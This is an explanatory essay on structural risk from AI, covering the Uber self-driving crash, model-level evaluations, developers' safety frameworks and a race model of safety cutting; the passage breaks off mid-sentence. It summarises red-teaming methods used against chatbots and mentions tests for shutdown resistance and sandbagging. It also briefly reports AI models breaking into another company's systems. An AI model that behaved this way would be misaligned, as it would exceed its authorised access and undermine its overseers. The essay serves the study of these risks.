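# Structural risk from AI and the absence of a model-level test for it

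## The 2019 argument for looking at structure

Structural risk from artificial intelligence (AI) arises from how AI changes the incentives and environment in which people and organisations act, or from how existing incentives shape the building and use of AI. Writers on AI policy usually discuss it alongside two more familiar kinds of risk, misuse and accident. Misuse risk is the risk that people use an AI system to do harm, most clearly with malicious intent. Accident risk is the risk that an AI system causes harm by behaving in ways its makers did not intend. Structural risk can exist even where nobody means harm and every system works as designed, because the situation pushes people towards dangerous choices.

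Developers of large AI models now test individual models for signs of misuse risk and accident risk, but they have no comparable test for structural risk. Researchers disagree about whether such a test is impossible, possible but not yet built, or the wrong thing to ask for.

The argument behind that disagreement appeared on 11 February 2019 on Lawfare, a website about law and national security. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued that sorting AI risks into misuse and accidents leaves out a great deal. Remco Zwetsloot was then a doctoral student in political science at Yale, and Allan Dafoe directed the Center for the Governance of AI at the University of Oxford. Governments were writing AI policy quickly. Nearly 20 national plans had appeared, and the US Congress had just created a national security commission on AI. Zwetsloot and Dafoe worried that these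 efforts would address too few problems with too few kinds of solution.

### The last step of the causal chain

The article describes misuse as any unethical use of AI. Its examples are realistic fake video and audio for political disruption, automated phishing, and small drones that find their own targets and act as flying bombs. People who worry about misuse stress that the same technology can be used for good or bad ends, and they look for ways to keep it from bad actors, such as reviewing research before publication.

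The standard example of an accident is a self-driving car that misreads its surroundings and crashes. The remedies for such accidents are technical. Researchers try to make systems interpretable, so that people can partly understand how they work, and robust, so that they do not fail badly in conditions their designers did not foresee.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe did not object to research on misuse or accidents, but they argued that both look only at the last step of a causal chain, which is either the person who misused the technology or the system that misbehaved. Policy then focuses on that step too, through ethical guidelines for engineers, bans on obviously dangerous technology and punishment for culprits. The chain is often much longer, and its earlier steps offer more places to intervene.

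"Thinking About Risks From AI: Accidents, Misuse and Structure" illustrates structural risk with the railways of 1914. On one prominent account of the First World War's origins, interlocking railway schedules meant that a European state had to mobilise its army quickly and completely or not at all, so a government that feared attack could not take a small precaution and wait. Many scholars also hold that the war grew largely out of defensive decisions and uncertainty. If so, the railways helped to cause a catastrophe while working as intended. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered, as the article acknowledges. The example shows what a structural cause would look like, but it is weak evidence that such causes are common.

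Social scientists distinguish between agency and structure. An explanation by agency points to what some person or group did, and an explanation by structure points to the situation that made the act likely. Zwetsloot and Dafoe applied this distinction by asking what would have happened if one agent had behaved differently, for example if the malicious user had lacked access or the engineer had taken more care. If the danger would have fallen a lot, the misuse and accident perspectives are appropriate. The structural perspective assumes that in many situations the risk would have stayed about the same. They compared this to an avalanche, where asking how the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set the snow moving.

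Much of the argument depends on that assumption, and the article gives no procedure for checking it in a particular case. Later writers still tightened it into a definition. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) defines structural risks as harms that arise from interactions among several people, organisations or AI systems, and that would not have been prevented by changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls. (Alignment here means how well what an AI system pursues matches what people want from it.) *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) keeps a similar three-way division but uses the word "systemic" for effects that emerge as AI enters larger social and economic systems and that don't require any single AI system to behave badly.

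The 2019 question is about the level of risk, while the 2025 definition is about a harm and whether one change would have prevented it. The 2019 paper mostly described structure as a perspective to use alongside the others, which left room for the later objection that structure is a way of looking at any harm rather than a separate class of harms.

### How AI could change the structure

On this account, AI can alter the situation in which people make decisions, and the existing situation can also affect how people build and use AI.

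Zwetsloot and Dafoe were interested in how AI could change a situation so that it would pressure even competent and well-meaning decision-makers into costly or risky choices. They suggested looking for this pressure by asking whether the technology makes defensive preparations look like offensive ones and whether it spreads easily to new users. They also suggested asking whether it creates trade-offs between private gain and public harm, or between a system's safety and its performance, and whether it makes competition look more winner-take-all.

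Their fullest example is nuclear deterrence, which depends on second-strike forces. These are weapons that a state could still fire after absorbing a nuclear attack, such as submarines and mobile missiles, which are hard for an enemy to find. Some analysts have suggested that AI, together with other new technologies, could let a rival collect and process enough sensor data to track these forces and perhaps destroy them along with their command systems. A state that believes this has a reason to escalate early in a crisis, before it loses the ability to respond, even if its aims are purely defensive.

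The war that followed might involve no AI, only old missiles and people making every decision to launch. AI would still have raised the risk of war by changing what each government feared about the other. Zwetsloot and Dafoe claimed that the scenario illustrated the mechanism and deserved attention, not that it was likely.

They sketched the other examples more briefly:

- In cyber operations, AI may strengthen attack more than defence, which would add to the pressure on states to break into each other's networks pre-emptively and to escalate fast.
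- Markets may tend towards monopoly if AI gives large companies increasing returns to scale.
- Employers may replace workers if AI makes capital a more attractive substitute for labour.
- Privacy may erode if AI makes personal data easier to collect, distribute and sell.

Every item on the list is qualified by an "if" or a "may". That caution was fair in 2019, and it still applied to some newer forms of structural risk in early 2026. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools, describes the structural worry as agents replacing human operators on a large scale. Actions would then happen faster, resemble one another more because the agents are trained similarly, and involve no people. The paper calls these risks "mostly theoretical" and says they had not yet materialised.

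### How structure shapes AI: the Uber crash

Zwetsloot and Dafoe used a real case to illustrate influence in the other direction. On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo with an experimental self-driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had built the system, and an Uber employee sat behind the wheel to supervise it.

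Commentators at first blamed brittle vision software, as an accident perspective would suggest. But Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote that the car detected Herzberg early enough for its emergency braking system to prevent the crash, and that engineers had deliberately turned the system off. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make their vehicle look bad next to competitors'. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit. More or better engineers might have helped, but on this account career and market pressures would still have encouraged them to take risks.

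The official investigation was unfinished when the Lawfare article appeared. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, had issued a preliminary report in May 2018. According to Fox Business' *Uber Arizona fatality*, that report gave Uber's explanation that it kept emergency braking off under computer control to reduce erratic driving. The Los Angeles Times (2018) reported the agency's warning that its information could change and that it was too early to draw conclusions. The NTSB's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), came nine months after the Lawfare article and supports some parts of the article's account better than others.

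The claim about early detection is partly right. Radar picked up Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. It switched among "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and discarded her earlier positions each time the label changed, so it could not predict that she was crossing. Its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The software did not register an emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact. The commentators who blamed perception therefore had a point. When Uber later simulated the crash with newer software, the system classified Herzberg correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time.

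The car had two automatic systems for emergency braking, and Uber had limited or disabled them for different reasons. Uber's own software delayed its response by one second whenever avoiding a collision required very hard braking (above about 0.7 g), and it did not alert the operator when the delay began. After the delay, it braked hard only if that would prevent the collision entirely, not to soften an impact. Uber told the NTSB that it feared false alarms, in which the car would manoeuvre violently to avoid hazards that did not exist.

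Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking, a separate system, switched off whenever Uber's software drove. The companies said this was because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and because the brake module had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo simulated how its system would have performed with ideal sensors, using 20 variations in Herzberg's walking speed and angle. The car avoided her in 17 of them and slowed to under 10 mph before impact in the other three. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and worked out the braking priority with Volvo, so engineers could remove the conflict once the company chose to work on it.

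The NTSB's final report does not mention rivals or the chief executive as motives for disabling the brakes. That part of the story closely matches a late-2018 Business Insider investigation, which drew on internal documents and seven current and former employees. In November 2017 a product manager circulated a document that allowed only one "bad experience" per ride in a planned demonstration. Two days later several engineers announced by email that they were turning off the car's ability to brake or swerve hard on its own. The timing is suggestive, but the email gave safety as the reason, saying that sudden manoeuvres could endanger other drivers. Insiders inferred the link to pleasing the boss. Uber's safety report after the crash is firmer evidence of bad incentives. In it, the company conceded that some of its measures of progress had created "perverse incentives". One such measure was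 the distance a car drove without human help, which could discourage operators from taking the wheel.

Investigators instead identified the operator's inattention as the probable cause. She was streaming a television show on her phone and spent about a third of the driving time looking down. The NTSB calculated that if she had been paying attention, she would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin reacting in time to prevent the crash.

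A change in one person's behaviour would probably have saved Herzberg's life, so the crash would probably not count as a structural harm under the 2025 definition. The 2019 wording fits the case better because it concerns the level of risk. People are poor at watching over automation that rarely fails, and Uber identified 18 operators who broke its phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018, even though it seldom checked the videos. About five months before the crash, it had also cut the crew of each car from two operators to one, which allowed it to run more test vehicles. A different operator might well have prevented this death, but replacing one person would have done little to reduce the risk of another.

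The NTSB listed Uber's weak risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and inadequate measures against their inattention as contributing factors, and traced all of these to the company's safety culture. It also listed Arizona's insufficient oversight. Arizona did not require developers to apply to the state if they tested with an operator in the car. Federal safety self-assessments were voluntary, and 16 developers had submitted one, while 62 held testing permits in California alone. Zwetsloot and Dafoe had argued that governments relieve structural pressure through regulation and liability law, and that regulators often lack the resources and competence to do so. The investigators' findings support that claim better than they support the story about competitors and the brake.

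The difficulty grows between countries because no higher authority can impose rules on them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe cited Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, who understood that autonomous weapons could fail dangerously. But he expected the United States to adopt them if its adversaries did so first and gained an advantage by operating "at machine speed".

### What the authors asked for

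One of the article's two closing proposals was to bring social scientists and historians into AI policy. People worried about misuse already drew on biotechnology and other dual-use fields, and people worried about accidents drew on machine learning. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted to add people who study how war, segregation or climate change can come about without anyone wanting them. They admitted that social scientists would need help from technical colleagues to understand AI systems, and that those outside economics had been slow to take an interest.

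The other proposal was to start work on collective norms and institutions. If a situation pushes everyone towards risk, one company or country that holds back may achieve little, so the parties have to act together. The authors wrote that this requires a shared definition of the problem, agreement on where to draw lines, technical means to monitor those lines, and political means to punish whoever crosses them. They cited the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals as evidence that rivals sometimes manage this.

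They did not propose a test, and the article contains no measure of structural risk and no threshold at which a developer should stop. The closest it comes to a method is its set of questions about offence and defence, diffusion and competition, which an analyst would ask about a technology and its surroundings. They expected the answers to be hard to get, because the effects of technological change are very hard to predict.

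### What a test of a model looks like

In a model-level test, testers give one model a set of tasks, record what it outputs or does, and apply a scoring rule. The model is a trained program, such as the one behind a chatbot, and it may have tools, such as a web browser or a way to run code. Another team can repeat the test with the same model and tasks and compare scores.

In red teaming, people or programs act as adversaries and try to make a system produce harmful results. A tester might pose as someone seeking instructions for a weapon and keep rephrasing the request until the model complies or the tester gives up. The test produces a list of failures, often with a success rate for each kind of attack. A test with no failures shows only that these attackers found none in the time they had.

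A dangerous-capability evaluation checks whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as an offensive cyber operation. Testers might connect the model to a practice network with known weaknesses and measure how far it gets. They try to get its best performance, because underestimating the model gives false comfort.

A propensity evaluation checks whether a model tends to act harmfully when it could. Testers might set a task that the model can complete honestly or by cheating, and count how often it cheats. Some writers in 2023 called this an alignment evaluation.

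Red teaming and dangerous-capability evaluations mostly address misuse, and propensity evaluations mostly address accidents, although the match is loose. Uber's car illustrates the structural risk that all of them miss. A good test of the driving software could have revealed that it lost track of people who crossed outside a crosswalk, but not that the company had halved the crew of each car or measured progress in ways that rewarded operators for keeping their hands off the wheel. Some later writers leave structural risk out of model evaluation for roughly this reason.

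## The view that no test of a single model can show structural risk

Anyone who tests a model has to hold most of the world constant. On the strictest view, such a test cannot show structural risk, because the risk depends on the conditions that testers hold constant. A rival company may speed up, or two governments may stop trusting each other, without changing the model or its score.

Some people who hold this view helped design the tests, and they consider testing essential for assessing the risks of misuse and accidents. Their claim is about what a test score can show, so the assumptions behind particular tests matter.

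### Red teaming in 2021 and 2022

Early red teaming of language models dealt mainly with offensive replies from chatbots. The usual cautionary example was Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft withdrew in 2016 after hostile users provoked it into sending racist and sexual tweets.

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), most of them at the AI company DeepMind, used a language model in place of a hostile user. This model wrote questions for a chatbot with 280 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) judged whether each of the chatbot's answers was offensive.

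In the simplest version, the question-writing model continued a list of questions to ask someone. It produced half a million usable questions, and the classifier flagged 18,444 of the answers, or 3.7%, as failures. The researchers then trained the question-writing model by rewarding it for drawing offensive answers. The most aggressive version succeeded more than 40% of the time, though mostly by repeating one trick. About 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", such as asking the chatbot what it would do if it were invisible.

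That trained version resembles a determined attacker. The simple version is closer to an ordinary user who unexpectedly gets an offensive answer, since only 2.3% of its questions were offensive. In both cases the score came from the same function, which Perez and colleagues write as r(x, y), where x is the question, y is the answer and r is the classifier's verdict. Because the score depends only on the question and answer, two chatbots that gave identical answers to the same questions would get identical scores, even if one had a hundred users and the other a hundred million, or if one company faced intense competition and the other had no competitors.

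For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues at Anthropic, another AI developer, recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States to attack language models. They collected 38,961 attacks, compared with about 5,000 conversations in a similar public dataset from 2021. The researchers told workers to "make the AI behave badly". After each turn, a worker picked the more harmful of two possible replies, and at the end of the conversation rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. The researchers did not define harm, so workers used their own judgement. About 50 people produced some 80% of the attacks, so the dataset largely reflects the ideas of a fairly small group.

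The study compared four kinds of model at three sizes, from 2.7 billion to 52 billion parameters. Models trained on human ratings of their answers became harder to attack as they grew, while the other kinds showed no clear trend with size. Models that generated sixteen replies and kept the least harmful were the hardest to attack, though often because they were evasive.

Ganguli and colleagues assigned workers to models at random and did not tell them which one they were attacking. This is good experimental practice because differences between workers, such as skill or mood, tend to cancel out across the models, which makes the comparison fair. But a structural analysis is concerned with people's circumstances, including what they stand to gain, whom they fear and what they expect others to do. Better controls therefore give a clearer picture of the model but less information about those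 circumstances.

### Capability and propensity evaluations

A year later, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) proposed tests for much larger harms. The group behind it included people from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and research institutes. The paper defined extreme risks as harms on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or comparable social and political disruption, such as a war between states.

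Capability evaluations were to cover nine dangerous abilities, including cyber offence, manipulation, help with acquiring weapons, and spreading copies of itself. Propensity evaluations were to test whether a model would resist shutdown or pursue goals nobody had given it.

One of Google DeepMind's projects at the time is an example of such a test. In a game called "Make-me-say", the model chats with a person who does not know the aim and tries to get them to say a word chosen in advance. The result can show that the model is good at steering people, but not whether a political party would pay for that skill or whether its opponents would then feel obliged to pay for it too.

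Testers of misuse face a similar gap, because they don't know who will use the model or how hard those people will try. Shevlane and colleagues proposed a pessimistic rule to deal with this: developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough for extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it is misaligned. The tester then doesn't need to estimate how many terrorists there are, because a model that cannot help build a weapon cannot help even the most determined terrorist build one.

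Testers now give models tools and long tasks that the chatbots of 2022 could not have attempted. But a developer's tests still mainly measure what its own model can do.

### The risks that safety frameworks track

Developers have written capability evaluations into safety frameworks, their published policies on which risks they test for and what they will do when a model reaches a threshold. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has three "Tracked Categories": biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A second list covers risks that need more research before OpenAI tracks them fully:

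- long-range autonomy, meaning long sequences of harmful action without human direction
- sandbagging, meaning deliberate underperformance on tests
- autonomous replication and adaptation
- undermining safeguards
- nuclear and radiological threats

Structural risk is on neither list, and the criteria for tracking a risk make it hard to add. A tracked risk has to be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either immediate or impossible to remedy. A risk is measurable if OpenAI can build or adopt capability evaluations that closely track the potential for the harm. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* described the tracked categories as areas where the company already has mature evaluations.

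Zwetsloot and Dafoe's nuclear scenario, in which a government escalates early because it fears for its second-strike forces, would have trouble meeting the rules. It offers a plausible causal path to a severe and immediate harm, but no test of a single model closely tracks how much two governments fear each other. The scenario probably also fails the "net new" rule, since states could fight a nuclear war with the tools of 2021. Slow harms, such as the gradual loss of jobs, would conflict with the rule about immediacy.

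Some of the tracked categories bear on structural risk. OpenAI worries that a model with high cyber capability may upset the balance between attack and defence, an effect that Zwetsloot and Dafoe had also listed. Its self-improvement category covers the possibility of AI research accelerating beyond what current oversight can handle. A capability score helps assess both risks, so such tests are relevant to structural risk.

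But the score is only part of the answer. In November 2026, OpenAI gave a small group of vetted customers access to a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. OpenAI's researchers had already used the model to find 81 serious flaws in the Firefox browser, and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had begun to release fixes. The same ability would help an attacker. Whether the model helps attackers or defenders more depends on who has access to it and how fast maintainers fix their software, and neither changes the model's capability.

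OpenAI wrote a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. It covers four risks: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. On manipulation, the company concedes part of the argument against model-level tests. It believes that monitoring after release may handle many of these risks, such as campaigns to influence public opinion, better than evaluations before release. The framework is still aimed at severe harms, including cases where a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. Harm that builds up through millions of ordinary uses would not meet that threshold, because it does not come from a single incident.

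Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework follows a similar logic. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* says the company evaluates whether a model can cause harm and, if it can, adds security measures and limits on deployment. Anthropic's counterpart is its Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI says its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel those in Anthropic's policy.

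These frameworks keep changing. In August 2026, after OpenAI models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*, The Free Press Journal reported in *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The company kept using the existing cybersecurity threshold in the meantime. On 1 September, OpenAI published *Path to Astra*, in which it gave a model its highest cyber rating for the first time.

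That November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations would examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. This brought in more testers and let them examine some of the company's own practices. The announced subjects did not include pressure from competitors.

### Two exclusions and their reasons

Shevlane and colleagues put structural risks outside the scope of their proposal. They wrote that model evaluation "sheds less light on these risks" because the risks "depend so heavily on factors external to the model". They cited the 2019 Lawfare article, which Allan Dafoe had co-written before moving to Google DeepMind. Dafoe was the last author of the new paper, so ignorance of the structural argument can't explain the exclusion.

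"Less light" is a weaker claim than "no light". Every risk from AI depends partly on the world outside the model, and Shevlane and colleagues admitted this about the risks they did want to test. Their list of limitations begins with factors beyond the AI system. A model might later become more capable than it was during the test by using other models as tools, or society might be less resilient than expected. If outside factors limit every evaluation, a defender of the strict view has to explain why they rule out tests for structural risk but not tests for other risks.

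Assuming the worst case works badly in tests for structural risk, though it works in tests for misuse. A misuse tester can replace the unknown user with the worst plausible one and still separate dangerous models from harmless ones. But if a tester of structural risk assumes that every rival is ruthless and every government panics, even a modest model looks dangerous, and most models get the same grade. If the tester assumes calm and trust instead, most models look fine. In both cases, the grade depends mostly on the tester's assumption rather than on the model.

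In some cases the model's real abilities hardly matter. A government in the nuclear scenario acts on what it *believes* a rival's AI can do. If testers established that the system couldn't find a single submarine, but the government never heard of the result or didn't trust it, the crisis would unfold in the same way. A credible public test might calm that government, which is a good reason to run one, but the effect would depend on the testers' reputation as well as the score.

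The 2025 Google DeepMind paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* excludes structural risks on different grounds. It describes them as a much bigger category than the others, in which each risk will often need its own approach. They are also harder for a developer to address, because they often require "new norms or institutions to shape powerful dynamics in the world".

These are reasons why a developer cannot fix the problem alone, and they would hold even if someone invented a perfect way to measure it. They support dividing the work between companies and governments, but they don't show that measurement is impossible. The paper also sets aside mistakes, in which an AI system causes harm without recognising that it will, but does so because ordinary testing and safety engineering should be able to handle them.

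The paper adds that technical work can still help with structural risks. If developers learn to train models towards any chosen target, governments could require models to meet even loosely worded standards. The paper also treats a race to the bottom under competitive pressure as a serious danger, but looks to governance to prevent it, calling for wider agreement on safety standards.

### The wider duty proposed in 2019

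OpenAI researchers had earlier defined a developer's responsibilities more broadly. In July 2019, five months after the Lawfare article, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) adopted Zwetsloot and Dafoe's term "structural risks" in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. They divided responsible development into work on safety, security and structural risks. Work on structural risks included "work evaluating the structural impact of AI", and their examples of such risks were joblessness, military conflict and threats to political and social institutions.

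In Askell and colleagues' account, a responsible company would evaluate a system's potential social impact before release, and would be willing to delay the release or abandon the project. They expected this to take money and time, and perhaps to lose the company the advantage of being first. A company that does this work while its competitors do not may fall behind. They therefore treated responsible development as a collective action problem, in which all companies might prefer a careful industry but each still has a reason to hurry.

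Their analysis lends some support to the view that tests of single models miss the point. They named five conditions that make cooperation more likely:

- The companies trust one another.
- All of them gain a lot if everyone cooperates.
- A company loses little if it cooperates and the others do not.
- A company gains little by exploiting the others' restraint.
- All of them lose a lot if nobody cooperates.

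A tester cannot determine any of these from a model alone, because they describe how companies relate to one another and what the companies have at stake. Askell and colleagues did not offer a test for structural impact either. They seem to have used "evaluating" to mean research into social effects rather than a scored procedure.

The 2019 paper and the later exclusions therefore differ mostly over who is responsible for studying structural impact. Askell and colleagues made it a duty of the developer, although nobody had a method for it. The 2023 and 2025 papers concentrated on risks for which model evaluation or other technical work looked more promising. That made their task manageable but left open who should study the risks they excluded.

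### A race with the same technology and different outcomes

A small mathematical model makes the case for the strict view more precise. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which predates the term "structural risk" in this debate, describes several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team can go faster by taking fewer precautions.

Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. A team can therefore make up for a 0.1 shortfall in capability by lowering its safety level by 0.1. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

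Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 whoever causes it, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e = 0, a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and when e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no team can gain by changing only its own. They considered several assumptions about what the teams know. In the easiest case to follow, every team knows every other team's capability, and the outcome depends on the two most capable teams. The capability lead, Δ, is the gap between those two.

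Suppose the leader chooses safety s. The runner-up starts Δ behind, so it can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. It would then win, and its project would succeed with probability just under s − Δ. Since success is worth 1 and disaster 0, overtaking is worth about s − Δ to the runner-up.

The runner-up can also let the leader win. The leader then succeeds with probability s, and the runner-up values that success at 1 − e, so this choice is worth (1 − e)s. The runner-up is indifferent when the two are equal:

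s − Δ = (1 − e)s

Subtracting s from both sides and rearranging gives es = Δ, and so s = Δ/e. If the leader were any safer than this, the runner-up would gain by overtaking. If the leader were less safe, it would add to the danger without needing to, because it would win anyway. Safety cannot exceed 1, so the full result is:

s = min(1, Δ/e)

Armstrong and colleagues make the argument about the runner-up in words, and this algebra makes it explicit. In the table below, the lead stays at Δ = 0.2 and only the enmity changes.

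| Enmity (e) | Leader's safety (s) | Value to runner-up of overtaking | Value to runner-up of letting the leader win | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0% |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 75% |
| 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 80% |

When enmity is 0.2, the leader can keep full safety and there is no disaster, but when enmity is 0.8, the leader keeps only a quarter of full safety and the chance of disaster is 75%. Each team's capabilities are the same in both cases, and cutting precautions speeds it up by the same amount. An evaluator with perfect capability scores for both teams would know that the lead was 0.2, but not whether the chance of disaster was zero or 75%.

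Teams can end up there without being reckless. Suppose that enmity is 0.8 and both teams begin with complete safety. The runner-up can take the lead by cutting its safety to just under 0.8. The leader wins it back by cutting its own to just under 1. They continue to take turns making small cuts until the leader is at 0.25 and the runner-up at 0.05. They stop there because any further cut would leave the runner-up worse off than if it let the leader win.

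The problem with worst-case assumptions also appears in the model. If a tester assumes that the two best teams are equally capable, then Δ is 0. At any enmity above zero, the leader's safety is then also 0, and disaster is certain whatever the teams can build.

The number of competitors matters too. Armstrong and colleagues assumed that each team's capability falls at random between 0 and a maximum, µ, and averaged over the possible leads. If µ is 0.5, their formula gives a 79% chance of disaster for two teams at an enmity of 0.8 and a 35% chance at 0.2. With five teams, the figures rise to 90% and 60%, because the two strongest of five tend to be closer in capability.

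### How far the race model carries the argument

The percentages illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts. Armstrong and colleagues provide no way to measure enmity between real companies or states. They assume that every team feels the same enmity towards every other, that the race has one winner, and that the teams go straight to the equilibrium. They acknowledge that a fuller model could include uncertain information about capabilities, different levels of enmity between teams, uncertainty about how safe each project is, and a gradual race.

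The assumption of a single finish line is perhaps the most doubtful. Askell and colleagues pointed out that companies may be in a perpetual race to stay ahead, and that being first is not always an advantage, because latecomers can learn from the pioneer's research and mistakes. If first place is worth little, teams have less reason to neglect safety. However, the central relationship may still hold in a perpetual race. Askell and colleagues cited research on such races in which a front-runner with a larger lead has less incentive to trade safety for speed.

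Technology also affects the outcome, which is a more serious difficulty for the strict view. The maximum capability, µ, represents how much skill matters compared with taking risks. When µ is high, a team gains relatively little by skimping on precautions, and in the model a high µ always lowers the danger. Armstrong and colleagues say the technology largely determines µ, and they suggest steering research towards approaches in which risk-taking brings little reward. Knowledge of the technology is therefore relevant to structural risk, but µ describes the process of building AI, and an evaluator would learn little about it by questioning a finished AI model.

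Another problem for the argument is that the disaster in this model comes from the finished AI, which its makers built with too few precautions. With enmity at 0.8, the winner's AI has only a 25% chance of success, and a good enough propensity evaluation might detect the flaw before anyone used the AI. The model has no stage at which a team tests its AI and holds it back. If a reliable test existed and the winner acted on the result, some of the danger would disappear. The test would still not show that enmity had caused the missing precautions, or that the next team would face the same pressure.

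The race therefore fits much better with the half of the 2019 account that describes how an existing situation shapes the AI people build. In the case of Uber's test cars, the result was a faulty system that a test could in principle have caught. In the nuclear scenario, AI shapes the situation instead, and the war may involve no faulty AI. The strict view is strongest there, because even a perfect test of the AI system would find nothing wrong with it.

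The mathematics also shows that one team's restraint can reduce the danger. If the lead is again 0.2 and enmity is 0.8, but the leader commits to complete safety, the runner-up wins with a safety level just under 0.8, and the chance of disaster falls from 75% to about 20%. Much of this danger might not count as structural under the 2025 definition, which depends on whether changing one party's behaviour would have prevented the harm.

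The leader has an incentive not to show restraint, though, because doing so would lower its expected value from 0.25 to about 0.16 by making it lose the race to a team it dislikes. Testing either team's AI would not reveal this incentive, and any policy meant to encourage restraint would have to change it.

### When test results enter the race

Tests meant to make AI development safer can also add to the competitive pressure on developers, even when the tests are accurate. Shevlane and colleagues warned that if developers share evaluation results, competitors may learn about a coming product and rush to release their own. Because dangerous abilities often go together with general ability, a company might also learn from the results that it is behind and sacrifice safety to catch up.

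The race model offers some support for the worry. In the model, disaster is least likely when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. With two teams, µ at 0.5 and enmity at 0.8, the chance of disaster is 69% in that case and 79% when every team knows all the teams' capabilities. Real developers are never that ignorant, and a published evaluation reveals only part of what a company can do, so publication could have a much smaller effect.

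Shevlane and colleagues suggested a compromise in which developers could tell one another promptly about unexpected alignment problems, but report dangerous capabilities only when a model passes a high threshold and withhold further details until deployment. Rivals would then learn about faults that affect everyone's safety without getting constant updates on who is ahead.

Secrecy about capabilities can also increase the risk of disaster. Armstrong and colleagues modelled the case where each team knows its own capability but not the others'. With two teams, µ at 0.5 and enmity at 0.2, disaster occurs 72% of the time, compared with 35% when capabilities are public. With µ at 3 and enmity at 0.8, secrecy is safer, and disaster occurs 12% of the time, compared with 24% when capabilities are public. Whether a developer should publish a capability score thus depends partly on how hostile the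 competitors are and how much they can gain by cutting corners. Secrecy may also increase hostility, since Armstrong and colleagues warn that it can hinder trust and make agreements harder to reach.

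## The view that evaluation should be widened to people and society

Some researchers agree that a test of one model leaves out the conditions around it, but they think evaluation can be widened to include them. Testers who don't know how people will use a model, or how institutions will respond, can study those people and institutions instead of assuming the worst. On this view, evidence about structural risk is missing largely because few people have looked for it, and existing social science methods could supply some of it.

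Uber's test cars fit this view well. The company could have studied its operators with existing methods. It could have checked its videos more often to learn how many operators looked at their phones, and it could have compared how well one-person and two-person crews paid attention before it cut crews from two people to one.

### Capability, human interaction and systemic impact

A detailed version of the proposal came from Google DeepMind in 2023, the same year that Shevlane and colleagues left structural risks out of their own proposal. In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023) proposed evaluating generative AI (systems that produce text, images, audio or video) at three layers: capability, human interaction and systemic impact.

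This view comes from safety engineering. In industries that handled hazardous materials, engineers used to check separately how each part of a process could fail, and treat the sum of these checks as an assessment of the whole. This works poorly where software and people interact freely, because parts that each passed inspection, such as a language model tested on its own, can cause harm in combination.

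The capability layer covers the tests that developers already run on models, along with checks of training data, filters and energy use. The human-interaction layer covers how people use a system and how it affects them. Evaluation at this layer always involves human participants. The systemic-impact layer covers a system's effects on institutions, markets, society or the environment.

Weidinger and colleagues explain the layers using the example of misinformation. At the capability layer, testers measure how likely a system is to produce false statements, for example by asking a chatbot thousands of questions with known answers and counting the errors. The count doesn't show whether anyone believes the false answers.

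Whether people believe a system's false output depends on who uses the system, in what setting, and whether the product clearly labels its output as machine-made. Researchers can study this at the human-interaction layer, for instance by showing people the same false answer with and without a label and later asking them what they think is true. Weidinger and colleagues also cite experiments in which people believed false stories more readily as video than as text.

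At the systemic layer, false content could damage public knowledge or trust in shared media. Whether this happens depends on a society's norms for sharing information and on whether it has fact-checkers and other institutions that people accept as authoritative. Two countries could adopt the same chatbot, with the same error rate, and suffer very different amounts of harm. Outside conditions mattered just as much in Armstrong and colleagues' race model, but Weidinger and colleagues think researchers can measure them.

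They list three groups of methods for doing so:

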